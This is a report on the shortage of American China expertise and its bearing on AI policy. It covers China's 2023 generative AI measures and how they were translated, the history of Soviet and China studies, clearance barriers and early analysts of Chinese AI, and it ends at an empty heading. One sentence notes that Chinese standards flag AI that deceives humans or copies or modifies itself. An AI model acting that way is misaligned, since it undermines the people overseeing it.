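# The shortage of China expertise in the United States and its effects on AI governance and national security research

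## What China expertise is and how it bears on AI policy

The United States government makes major decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) in China, such as which chips American firms may sell there and whether to negotiate with Beijing over AI's dangers. Those decisions depend on beliefs about what Chinese officials and companies want and what they can build. Few people in Washington have the training to check those beliefs against Chinese sources.

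China expertise is the ability to explain and anticipate Chinese policy, and for AI it has four components. An analyst needs Mandarin because much of the evidence never appears in English; the Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative think tank, noted this about provincial documents in particular. The analyst also needs to know the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs) well enough to tell a binding order from a professor's proposal. By spending time in the country, the analyst learns how officials and firms behave after a rule is issued. Technical knowledge of AI helps the analyst judge whether a company could comply with the rule.

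Sihao Huang, whom the careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed in 2024, comes close to having all four. Huang was born in Guangzhou, grew up in Singapore, studied industrial policy in Beijing during the 2022–23 academic year, and later worked on semiconductors at RAND, an American research organisation.

Such people are rare partly because gaining one component of the expertise can make another harder to gain. Many government jobs require a security clearance, and years in China can count against an applicant. In *China-related AI safety and governance*, 80,000 Hours cites a warning to this effect from Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Yet the Boren Awards, which pay for future federal employees to study languages and cultures abroad, list China among their preferred destinations. 80,000 Hours says it does not know how much time in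 China harms a career, but suspects that working for a foreign newspaper does less harm than working for a body tied to the Chinese government. People with close ties to China are the most likely to already speak the language, but they face extra scrutiny in some American workplaces, even in jobs that need no clearance.

Access on the Chinese side has narrowed too. The US-China Education Trust (USCET, 2026) estimates that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, most of them undergraduates on short programmes. In *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), Jonah Victor describes journalists struggling to get visas, American researchers facing new obstacles in their fieldwork, and police investigating or even detaining private analysts.

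### Where the analysts work

How much of this work the public can read depends on the employer. Academics are the freest to publish, though they don't see classified material. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, publishes a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. Think tanks are non-profit organisations that research policy, and they also publish most of their work because they aim to inform policymakers. The Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* draws mainly on Chinese sources, and its readers include intelligence and military staff.

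Federally funded research centres are privately run bodies that do long-term research under contract for the government, which has a say in what they publish. Some of their work is made public. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) includes a report on US–China cooperation over AI rules from Sandia National Laboratories, which Honeywell runs for the Department of Energy. Military colleges publish their own journals, and staff who write for them normally go through a security review. The National Defense University's journal carried a 2025 study of how *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, covers AI.

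Intelligence agencies publish the least, though Erickson notes in *Studying a Closing China* that Victor's article appeared in a journal of the Central Intelligence Agency. Other government offices report publicly, including the Congressional Research Service and the Defense Department, which sends Congress an annual assessment of China's military. Private advisory firms keep most of their findings for paying clients, but one of them, Trivium China, publicly released a study of the Chinese state's register of generative AI products.

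People do move between these employers. Jordan Schneider, who has a master's degree from Peking University, worked for the research firm Rhodium Group and founded the newsletter ChinaTalk. He is also an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, according to a CNAS staff page.

### Reading the 2023 rules on generative AI

China's rules on generative AI, the software that produces text, images and other content on request, are a fair example of what China experts' daily work involves. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft for comment. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) presents the Chinese text alongside an English translation by four specialists. The final text is dated 10 July. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces an English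 version by the website China Law Translate as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

An analyst starts by checking which agencies signed the rules. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six more agencies joined it in issuing the final rules, including the state planning commission and the ministries of science and of industry (Library of Congress, *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized*, 2023). In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, the legal scholars Sun and Zeng take this as a sign that the CAC lost ground and that other agencies will oversee the promotion of AI.

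The legal rank of the Measures is easy to get wrong. China's legislature passes laws, its cabinet issues administrative regulations, and ministries issue departmental rules, which must give way to both. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, places the Measures among departmental rules. Sun and Zeng call them an "administrative regulation", which is natural English but in Chinese usage names the tier above. SESEC is right, because agency heads signed the Measures and Article 21 refers violations to "laws and administrative regulations" before it sets any penalty of its own. The word "interim" in the title can also mislead. The Measures have bound companies since 15 August 2023, and DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026) still lists them among the rules in force in China, which has no single AI law.

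Then the analyst lays the two texts side by side.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to increase these qualities |
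| Illegal output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop it, remove it, make corrections by means such as retraining, and report it; no three-month deadline |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such article |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No explicit ban |
| Security assessment | Every service open to the public | Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" |
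| Penalties where other law is silent | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension |

Most of the changes in the final text require companies to make an effort rather than guarantee a result, so a company must show that it tried to make its model's output truthful but no longer answers for the truth of everything the model produces. Sun and Zeng think the drafters had accepted that nobody can vouch for internet data on the scale these models need. Companies including Baidu and SenseTime had commented on the draft, and Sun and Zeng think the comments "appear" to have influenced the revision. That is a reasonable inference from the timing, but there is no other evidence, and officials do not have to explain such changes.

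Some of the changes softened the rules less than they appear to. The deleted fines applied only where other laws had no relevant provision, and the final text still refers violations first to the cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws, which have their own fines. The final text also drops the draft's real-identity rule, but that rule was based on the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force. Even specialists miss details like these. Sun and Zeng summarise the new duty on illegal output as stopping, removing and reporting it, but Article 14 also keeps retraining as a means of correction.

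The rules on political content hardly changed between the April draft and the final text. Both versions require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid anything that incites the overthrow of the state. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview, Ding predicted a month before the final text appeared that political control of content would stay and that the data requirements would soften, as the data-storage rules under the Cybersecurity Law had some years earlier. A single forecast proves little about forecasters, but this one came from knowing how Chinese drafts usually develop, which the April text could not have shown.

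### Why translation is not interpretation

A machine translation can make it harder to see that a Chinese regulation is binding. An April 2024 English printout of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) appears to be a browser's automatic translation. The line below the agencies' names reads "make No. 15". The Chinese character can mean "to make", but here it means "order", so the line should read "Order No. 15". The mistake hides the clearest sign that the text is binding. The website Digital Watch has the same error in its English version, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which it labels unofficial.

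The printout also gives the CAC three different names, which makes one regulator look like three. It calls AI companies "processors" of personal information, while China Law Translate calls them "handlers". In European privacy law, a processor follows someone else's instructions, but the Chinese term covers whoever decides how to use the data and therefore carries the main responsibility. People in AI safety relied on such texts. For example, a post on the forum LessWrong circulated the April draft, the *Administrative Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), under the heading "Auto-translated".

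Better software is now widely available and would correct those errors, but it would help less with meaning that lies outside the document. For example, "public opinion properties" and "social mobilization" sound as if they describe campaigning apps. Ding explains them as official terms for online services whose content the state wants companies to police, and expected firms to turn to business software to avoid being covered by them. If that reading is right, the narrower assessment rule in the final text gives relief to makers of office tools but very little to anyone with a public chatbot.

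The draft also made companies responsible as producers of "generated content", a new and undefined term, while the final text calls them producers of "online information content". Sun and Zeng recognised the second phrase from the CAC's 2019 provisions on internet content, so the change ties chatbots to existing duties, though it remains unclear how those duties apply to a company whose users write the prompts. Filing practice also goes beyond the text. Article 17 mentions the filing of algorithms, but the law firm Haldanes describes two tracks, one for algorithms and another for generative AI models.

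Technical standards set the numbers that companies must meet. Under the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a provider may not collect data from a source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET's English translation of the final version is dated 28 May 2026.

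That translation required a judgment about the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". The standard's drafters chose "security" for their English title, but CSET's translator used "safety", reasoning that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse. The same standards committee, TC260, had used "safety" in the English version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). An American looking for signs that China cares about AI safety will find more or fewer of them depending on which translation they read. CSET's choice is defensible, but neither English word fits all 31 risks well, since they range from leaks of personal data to political content that the state censors.

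Careful human translators also have to choose a reading when the Chinese is ambiguous. In DigiChina's translation, the April draft applies to the development and use of generative AI products "and to the provision of services to the public". The Chinese sentence has no "and", and it can equally mean that the rules apply only to those who develop or use such products to serve the public. On that reading, the draft never covered pure research, and the exemption for research in the final text was more a clarification than a concession.

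Wagner and colleagues, who have backgrounds in China studies or work experience on China or AI, warn that machine translation is "useful but imperfect" and that a firm grasp of the field is hard to gain even for people who know the language and have spent years in the country. They also distrust any sentence that says "China does X", because the party-state is made up of bodies and people with their own aims. The change of signatures between April and July 2023 is a small example of this.

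### The policy questions that depend on it

Of these questions, the one with the most money at stake is whether export controls on chips hold back Chinese AI. The answer depends on what firms have stockpiled, how fast domestic chipmaking improves and how officials respond. Huang attributed much of the progress of Chinese laboratories up to mid-2024 to American chips they had bought in the previous two years. If he is right, the effect of the controls had not yet shown.

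A single misreading of research on military AI can move markets. Baidu's share price fell sharply after the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese researchers had connected language models from Baidu and iFlytek to military applications. The newsletter *Pekingology* checked the academic paper and denied that any such link existed. Wagner and colleagues note that the newsletter has close ties to the party-state but think its objection has some merit, because the researchers seem to have prompted the models for advice on military situations rather than building them into weapons.

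Analysts have similar disputes about Chinese laboratories. A 2022 CSET report implied that China wanted artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Wagner and colleagues think the policies it quotes are about market share for Chinese firms. Choosing between these readings requires the Chinese originals. Analysts who know China well can still be wrong about its technology. Ding in 2023 and Huang in mid-2024 both estimated that Chinese language models were roughly one and a half to two years behind American ones, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American systems. The team that built it was educated entirely in China, according to Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech and what the US is overlooking*.

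Talks on AI risk need people who can tell which concerns the two governments share. In its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that supports the 2023 Measures, TC260 tells companies to watch for AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for its use in making biological or chemical weapons. An American negotiator could build on that. The same document also excludes information that Chinese law blocks from training data, so the negotiator would need to know whether a Chinese counterpart who says *anquan* means the dangers of AI or the control of information.

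## How the United States trained specialists on its rivals, 1946 to 2019

People who want the United States to train more China specialists often point to the Soviet Union, a rival that Americans barely understood in 1946 and were studying intensively ten years later. They tend to cite the claim that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had only 12 Russian speakers in 1948. The website Lawfare repeated this claim when introducing a ChinaTalk podcast episode on the lessons of Soviet studies.

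The statistic is wrong in that form. It probably comes from Kuhns (2022), an article on the CIA's first analytical office adapted from the preface to a 1997 collection of declassified documents. Kuhns counted 38 analysts in the office's Soviet and East European branch, 12 of whom spoke Russian. The historian Engerman gives both numbers in *How Philip Mosely helped Soviet Studies moderate American policy* but calls all 38 "Soviet analysts", although some presumably covered Poland or Hungary. The podcast introduction left out the 38 and applied the 12 to the whole agency. The CIA also ran spies and monitored foreign radio broadcasts, so it almost certainly employed other people who knew Russian.

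Kuhns also thinks 12 was a high number for the time, as were the nine who had lived in the Soviet Union. But only one of the 38 had a doctorate and six had no degree, and some of the graduates had studied subjects such as civil engineering or library science.

These analysts did rather well on the Soviet Union but badly on China. In March 1948, after the American military governor in Germany warned that war might come suddenly, they told President Truman that Moscow was not ready to risk one. In early October 1950 they judged that Chinese forces would not openly enter the Korean War, and they kept playing down the danger until 17 November, three weeks after Chinese troops had begun fighting. Most of the reasoning that Kuhns quotes is about Soviet interests, such as Moscow's prestige and its control over Beijing. The analysts gave much less thought to what China's own leaders might fear from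 an American army on their border.

### Building Soviet studies

*Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (Byrnes, 1976) reports that before the Second World War, most foreign countries had only a handful of American scholars studying them. The war drew hundreds of academics into government. Political scientists and historians analysed intelligence for the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime spy agency, and others taught languages to soldiers on university campuses. Engerman argued at the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* that Soviet studies began in this wartime work, before the Cold War. Area studies, in which scholars from several disciplines work together on one region, also began there.

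When the war ended, these scholars knew the officials and foundation staff who could pay for more. Columbia University opened its Russian Institute in 1946, and Harvard opened its Russian Research Center in 1948. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation were the first large funders, and the much richer Ford Foundation soon joined them. Engerman told Inside Higher Ed that much of the early work was clerical. Somebody had to obtain Soviet newspapers, translate and index them, and stop American postal inspectors from seizing them.

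Byrnes provides the best figures on funding. The Ford Foundation spent almost $300 million on international studies between 1952 and 1969. That was nearly double what the federal government gave to university language and area centres under its main programme between 1958 and 1969, which implies a federal total of a little over $150 million. Prices have risen roughly tenfold since. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because Ford's included work outside the United States. Both covered every region of the world, so neither measures spending on Soviet studies alone.

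The federal programme was Title VI of the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which Congress passed the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Title VI paid for university centres that taught a region's languages, history and politics. Sputnik helped the bill pass, but some of the ideas in it were older. The National Academies' *International Education and Foreign Languages* traces several provisions to William Parker, the head of the Modern Language Association, who had published a book on languages and the national interest in 1954. Parker later joined the Office of Education to help run the new programmes.

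By then the foundations had been paying for Soviet studies for more than ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Language and International Studies* credits Title VI and the foundations together with setting up area studies departments in the late 1950s and 1960s. Federal money made the support permanent. Congress moved Title VI into the Higher Education Act in 1980, as *A study of the legislative history and contemporary roles of international studies* recounts, and kept funding it after the foundations had shifted their focus elsewhere.

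Specialists also needed to visit the Soviet Union. In January 1958 the American and Soviet governments signed an exchange agreement. The Inter-University Committee on Travel Grants, a group of American universities, ran the academic exchanges. Byrnes helped found the committee and chaired it from 1960 to 1968, according to Indiana University's *International Research and Exchanges Board records, 1959-1982, bulk 1960-1969*. The International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX), founded in 1968, took over the committee's work in May 1969.

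American scholarly exchanges with the Soviet Union had already passed their first peak when IREX was founded, though IREX often gets the credit for opening the country to American scholars. More Americans went in 1964 and 1965 than in any other years between 1960 and 1972, and the number of applicants for 1964–65 remained a record for a decade. IREX was a non-governmental body. Its *Our History* names leading universities as its founders, with support from the Ford Foundation, two scholarly councils and the State Department. The founding documents called for an organisation "immune to political pressures from all sides".

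Some critics thought the exchanges benefited the Soviet Union more than the United States. In the 1980s the Heritage Foundation complained that Moscow had sent mainly scientists, who came to learn about American research. Opponents of academic ties with China now make much the same complaint.

### What the Soviet specialists changed

Engerman believes the new experts made American policy more cautious. In the early 1950s the Air Force paid Harvard to interview Soviet refugees. Some officers and members of Congress wanted information for choosing bombing targets, but the officials in charge of the contract wanted good sociology and mostly got it. Some people in Washington were then calling for the United States to push Soviet power out of Eastern Europe by force. The Harvard team concluded that the Soviet Union was a stable industrial society whose citizens broadly supported their government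 and would not welcome American invaders as liberators.

This shows that the scholars gave cautious advice, but not that the advice changed any decision. President Eisenhower's administration did abandon the idea of direct confrontation in Eastern Europe, but fear of nuclear war may be enough to explain that. Eisenhower was also willing to ignore specialists. He distrusted the CIA's estimates of Soviet economic growth, which were based on methods developed at RAND, because he could not believe that central planning would outperform a market.

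The pre-war state of the field also makes the effect hard to judge. By 1948, before most of the money arrived, the CIA's 38 analysts had concluded that Moscow wanted to avoid war. Whether Moscow wanted war was the most important question of the period, and the specialists trained later mainly confirmed what these poorly trained analysts had been telling the president.

The specialists also made large mistakes. Engerman says the Harvard project paid too little attention to political repression, so some of its moderation came from an incomplete picture. American scholars also wrote very little about the Soviet Union's non-Russian peoples. The Harvard historian Michael Karpovich supervised eight dissertations on them, but only one was published. Scholars neglected the subject partly because they expected national identity to fade as the country modernised, but in 1991 the Soviet Union broke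 apart along national lines.

Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991, gives a more favourable verdict in the CIA's *Watching the Bear*. He had relied on American intelligence about the Soviet Union and found it "right more often than not". But Matlock spoke Russian and had studied the country for decades, so he was better able than most readers of intelligence reports to tell good analysis from bad.

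### China studies without China

Derk Bodde, the first American to hold a Fulbright fellowship in China, went to Beijing in 1948 to translate a work of Chinese philosophy and happened to be there when the Communists took the city. China then closed to most Americans for about 25 years. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow's China Experts* (2026), Rosie Levine and Rush Doshi use Bodde's story to show how research inside a country, even an unfriendly one, can strengthen American expertise on it.

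Knowing about China became politically dangerous in the United States after 1949. Politicians looked for someone to blame for "losing" China, and the State Department forced out several of its most experienced China officers, including John Service and John Paton Davies. Researchers who stayed in the field worked mostly from Hong Kong or Taiwan, where they read mainland newspapers and interviewed refugees.

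Ford was again the main private funder, but on a smaller scale. *The Ford Foundation and the development of international relations in China* (Huo, Parmar and Perez Mena, 2026) uses the foundation's archives to trace about $30 million in spending on China studies between 1952 and 1970. That is about a tenth of what Byrnes reports Ford spent on all international studies over nearly the same years. In 1953 only ten of the 104 scholars Ford supported on Asia and the Middle East worked on China. The funding later grew, and in 1967 Ford gave $5 million to Columbia, Cornell, Harvard, Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley, partly to train specialists for teaching and government posts.

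Ford also tried to change policy. It gave $900,000 for a China programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, which ran from 1962 to 1966 and which the former CIA director Allen Dulles helped steer. Robert Scalapino, who ran Berkeley's Ford-funded China centre, had argued in a 1959 report for the Senate against continuing to isolate Beijing. Huo and colleagues conclude that the foundation helped build the consensus behind opening relations with China in the 1970s. If so, China specialists influenced American policy more clearly than Soviet specialists did. Whether they improved it depends on one's view of the engagement that followed, which many in Washington now regard as a historic mistake.

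Until the United States and China opened diplomatic relations in 1979, academic contact between them ran through the Committee on Scholarly Communication with the People's Republic of China. Three American scholarly bodies founded it in 1966, two years before IREX existed, although Levine and Doshi describe it as a successor to IREX. For its first few years, the committee had almost no contact with Chinese scholars. After President Nixon's visit in 1972, it arranged tours by delegations of scholars, but these were too short for serious research. Like IREX, it was a nongovernmental body with government backing and money from the Ford Foundation.

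### The Oksenberg memo

On 2 February 1977, less than two weeks after President Carter took office, Michel Oksenberg, the China specialist on the National Security Council staff, wrote to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Oksenberg was unimpressed by the government's analysis of China and more worried about who would be doing it later. He asked how the government could have 25 to 35 "top-flight Chinese intelligence analysts" between the ages of 40 and 55 in 15 to 20 years. He wrote that everyone agreed no such group would exist without action.

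Peter Mattis, a former intelligence analyst, brought the memo back to public attention in *No Easy Task* (The National Interest, 2015). Oksenberg's target is modest, but unlike most calls for more expertise, it specifies an age. An analyst of 45 in 1995 would have been 27 when Oksenberg wrote, so the government had to find most of these people almost immediately and keep them for nearly two decades.

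It "almost certainly" failed, according to Mattis's *Getting China Right from Carter to Obama* (2016). Mattis names five analysts of the 1990s who arguably met the standard, among them Robert Suettinger and Dennis Wilder, and allows for a few more. Nobody kept an official count, and "top-flight" is a matter of opinion. Oksenberg had also wanted analysts to have time in mid-career to study beyond their daily tasks. Mattis cites two articles by former officials and analysts suggesting that this had not happened by the 2000s.

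Mattis found the training of people who study the Chinese military especially haphazard. They learned on the job, so what they learned depended on their next assignment or contract. Government courses taught general analytical skills and little about China. When the intelligence agencies hired heavily in the 2000s, they gave each new analyst a narrower subject, so many knew one part of the Chinese military but few could explain the whole. This is an experienced insider's judgement, not a survey finding, but Mattis had just written a guide to the field and knew many of the people in it.

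Chinese sources were also hard to translate and obtain. The scholar David Shambaugh estimated around 2000 that a team of 30 to 40 skilled translators would need two or three years to clear the backlog of Chinese military writing before it could keep up with new work. Analysts who couldn't read Chinese depended on translations from the government's Open Source Center until the government stopped releasing them to the public. Some important books were sold only in China.

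In *The Future of U.S. Intelligence*, published in The National Interest, Mattis blames how agencies reward their staff. Managers judged analysts by their recent output, so a few months spent on language or deep research looked like wasted time. Kuhns describes the same incentive in the CIA of the late 1940s, where promotion depended on how much an analyst produced. The problem therefore predates the study of Communist China, and it persisted throughout the build-up of Soviet expertise.

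Admiral Robert Willard, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said in 2009 that China's military had outgrown most intelligence estimates every year for about a decade. Poor analysis would produce this pattern, but so could Chinese secrecy or a military budget that grew faster than China's own planners expected.

In 2015, when others said that the Obama administration lacked China experts, Elizabeth Economy of the Council on Foreign Relations replied that its officials were getting good results from Beijing and that results mattered more than credentials. Mattis partly accepts this and distinguishes between knowledge of China, skill in bargaining with it, and clarity about what the United States wants. An official can have any one of these without the others. Judging officials by their results is hard, though, because the results of a China policy may not appear until after the administration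 has left office.

### American students in China

After 1979 a new generation of Americans could learn about China by living there. Kennedy (2024), in *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling*, notes that the first agreement President Carter signed with the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping covered science and technology, and that it became the basis for academic ties. The number of Americans who went stayed low through the 1980s, and many programmes stopped for a time after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989.

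The usual source for student numbers is Open Doors, an annual survey by the Institute of International Education. It recorded just under 3,000 Americans in China in the 1999–2000 academic year and nearly 15,000 in 2011–12, the highest figure it has reported. The number had dropped below 12,000 by 2016, although Levine and Doshi write that 15,000 Americans were studying in China "a decade ago", which would be that year. By 2019 it was about 11,000, according to USCET, so the number had fallen by more than a fifth from its peak before the pandemic closed China's borders in 2020.

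These figures are a poor measure of how many specialists the country was training. Open Doors counts students who earn credit towards an American degree, so a business student on a three-week tour counts the same as someone who spends a year studying Chinese politics in Chinese. It also leaves out Americans who enrol directly for a Chinese degree. China's education ministry, which includes them in its count, reported about 21,000 American students in 2018.

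Nearly all of the decline in the Open Doors figures came between 2012 and 2016, and the figures then stayed level until the pandemic. The trade war that President Trump began in 2018 therefore cannot have caused the decline. China was losing American students to other destinations, while the total number studying abroad rose from about 283,000 in 2011–12 to about 347,000 in 2018–19.

Enrolments in Chinese at American universities also fell, by about 13 percent between 2013 and 2016, according to the Modern Language Association. Conditions in China were probably not the only cause, since students who just didn't want to live in Beijing could still have studied Chinese at home. Enrolments in most other foreign languages were falling too, and China's slower growth had made Chinese look like a less certain route to a business career.

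Conditions in China got worse. Beijing's air pollution became world news in January 2013, living costs rose, and the government tightened censorship and its supervision of foreigners after Xi Jinping took power in late 2012. It is hard to say how much each mattered. Pollution and cost would have discouraged short-term visitors most, while political controls did more harm to doctoral students who needed archives and interviews. So the overall figure could have recovered without any improvement in the supply of experts.

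The Obama administration announced in 2009 that it wanted 100,000 Americans to study in China over four years, but the annual number rose only slightly before it began to fall. The administration was promoting short stays, and at almost the same time Congress cut the programmes that taught specialists at home the language and background that make a long stay useful. Funding for Title VI and a related overseas programme fell by 40 percent, from about $126 million in 2010 to about $76 million in 2011.

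### Why few made a career of it

Most of the students who did go to China never became specialists. University hiring was the obstacle for those who considered an academic career. A political science department usually wants someone who can contribute to general theories of politics, and by the 1970s political scientists had come to prefer mathematical methods to deep knowledge of one place. Engerman quotes a participant in the debate who called the choice between discipline and area one of "rigor vs. mortis". In the 1990s the Social Science Research Council, which had done much to create area studies, shifted its support towards subjects that cross borders, such as migration.

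A young China scholar had to master a difficult language and compete on methods with colleagues who had spent the same years studying statistics. Close reading of Communist Party documents, the skill policy analysts need most, earned little credit in the journals that matter most for tenure. The pressure to compete on methods had some benefit, because it made scholars test their claims about China against evidence from other countries. But it produced more scholars who could use China as a case study than scholars who could explain a new directive from Beijing.

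Universities had also grown apart from the government. Philip Mosely, whom Engerman considers the most influential Soviet specialist of the Cold War, saw no conflict between scholarship and advising officials, sometimes in secret. That attitude died out in the 1960s, as academics learned that agencies had secretly paid for research in several fields and many of them opposed the Vietnam War. In 1968 young Asia scholars formed the Committee of Concerned Asian Scholars, which attacked the war and their profession's silence about it.

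Government agencies were partly to blame, as well as academics, because they had begun to want quick answers to narrow questions and had less patience for general research. One arrangement that bridged the gap between them was the National Council for Soviet and East European Research, founded in the late 1970s. It received government money but let scholars choose the projects on academic merit, and the researchers had to submit reports that went to government agencies. Engerman prefers it to the Minerva Initiative, a later Pentagon programme in which defence officials chose the topics and many of the people who judged the applications. China studies never had a council of comparable importance.

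For students who wanted to work on policy, the hard part was getting a first job. Think tanks commonly expected a master's degree, which often meant two years of fees and debt. Graduates then competed for internships that paid little or nothing. Even the White House did not pay its interns until 2022. Research assistant jobs often lasted only a year or two, so research assistants soon had to apply again. People with family money could more easily wait for a permanent job. Banks and consulting firms would hire Mandarin speakers immediately and pay them far more.

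These conditions affect young people in every branch of foreign policy, but they affect China specialists more because their training takes longer. Someone who studies European security can do useful work in English within a few years, while someone who starts Chinese at university may need several years of study and a long stay abroad before reading official documents with confidence. A two-year post is too short to justify that much training for either the employee or the employer.

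### The security clearance problem

Government work offered steadier employment, but many students believed that living in China would keep them from getting a security clearance. *America's China Talent Challenge*, by a USCET working group, calls this a "widespread perception" and says it discourages students from going. Agencies told the group that good candidates were not applying because they expected to be refused or feared a longer wait. The group gathered these views in consultations and gives no figures on how many applicants the government refused.

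Since 2017, all federal agencies have used the same standards for granting security clearances, set out in Security Executive Agent Directive 4. These standards do not list study in China, or in any other country, as a reason to refuse a clearance. Officials are concerned about foreign influence, so they consider whether an applicant has relatives, friends, money or property abroad that a foreign government could use to apply pressure, and whether that government is known to target Americans for secrets.

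A year in Beijing can make it harder to get a security clearance. Applicants must report foreign travel and close contacts with foreigners from the previous seven years. A student who made no lasting friendships has little to explain, since the rules count casual and infrequent contact in the applicant's favour. It is harder for one who married a Chinese citizen, or who still talks every week to a friend in a government ministry. Officials consider the applicant's whole life, but they must settle any remaining doubt against the applicant.

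This puts specialists in an awkward position, because the friendships that help them understand how Chinese officials think are the ones an investigator will ask about. Americans with family in China face the problem even if they have never studied there.

The government has reason for caution. Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers while applying for jobs at the State Department and the CIA, and pleaded guilty in 2010. USCET says Chinese agents have approached American students and recruited them in "a few documented cases". That is a very small number among the many thousands who have studied in China, though it would not include anyone who escaped detection.

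Applicants who have lived in China may wait longer even if they have nothing to hide. Investigators check where a person has lived and talk to people who knew them there, which is difficult in China. A delay of several months can lead a graduate with rent to pay and another offer to take the other job.

Little public data exists to show how far the fear is justified. Intelligence officials have reported to Congress on how many applications agencies deny, but have not broken the figures down by where applicants studied. The Defense Department publishes decisions in disputed cases involving contractors, and those about China tend to concern relatives, property or continuing contacts. These cases show little about how ordinary applicants fare, because they reach that stage only after officials have found a problem.

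Even complete figures on refusals would leave out students who avoided China to protect their chances of a government job, and those who studied there and then never applied for one. To measure that loss, researchers would have to survey students before they chose where to study.

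## The first analysts of Chinese AI, 2017 to 2021

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. Nobody counted how many people in Washington could read the plan in Chinese, but the early English-language work on it came from a group so small that its members repeatedly cited and thanked one another.

DigiChina, a joint project of Stanford University and the think tank New America, had a full English translation of the 2017 plan online by 1 August. People still rely on it. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, cited it in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, along with a CSET translation of China's 2025 "AI Plus" policy. DigiChina now publishes analysis as well as translations. *Beyond DeepSeek*, written with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, surveys China's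 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was the most thorough early study. It aimed to correct four beliefs: that China's planning for AI began with the 2017 document, that the central government ran the whole effort, that China was winning an arms race, and that nobody there discussed AI safety or ethics. The belief in a single, centrally run plan probably did the most harm, because it affects how outsiders read every other Chinese document.

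Ding argued against it by comparing the agencies the government put in charge at different times. An earlier three-year plan had given four bodies the job of promoting AI: the state planning commission, the ministries of science and of industry, and the internet regulator. The State Council's plan placed a new implementation office under the science ministry and left out the other three. When the government set up that office four months later, 15 agencies took part, and in December the industry ministry issued its own action plan. Cities were also acting independently. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan came out.

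Ding called this "some evidence" of infighting, and a list of agencies can hardly support a stronger claim, since it shows who won a place but not how. But there was a precedent in 2004, when prominent Chinese scientists used a special issue of *Nature* to attack an earlier national science plan that officials were still drafting. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding thought the struggle had continued into 2023, when the government raised the science ministry's standing but took away its control of research grants.

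The report also included an index of each country's share of the world's AI capacity, covering chips, data, research and the commercial sector. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in data. To close the gap, data would have to count for more than four times as much as each of the other factors. Ding described the index as a first cut, limited to measures available for both countries. It is a rough guide to 2018 and is little help in predicting how fast China would catch up.

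Some of Ding's material did not exist in English. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has a research institute whose 2017 book on AI called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells", and Ding translated the passages for the report. His newsletter later carried an essay by Zhou Zhihua, a leading computer scientist in Nanjing, arguing that researchers should not even touch "strong AI". Translation also corrected some English reports that had described the plan's economic targets as market sizes. The Chinese term means gross output, which also counts what industries sell to one another, so the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) is somewhat less impressive than it seemed. In September 2023, Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was better at inventing technologies than at spreading them through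 its economy.

Two other early readers, Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania, noticed in 2017 that the State Council's plan resembled AI reports the Obama administration had recently released. If the plan's drafters had studied those reports, some of the ideas that alarmed Americans came from their own government.

Ding's report thanks 18 people, including Kania, Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Helen Toner, who spent nine months of 2018 in Beijing studying Mandarin and China's AI sector. CSET's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019), a notice of press coverage, mentions that Toner and Ding also contributed to a DigiChina special report. A circle like this could check its members' work quickly, but few people outside it could catch a mistake that all its members shared.

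### A research centre with five years of money

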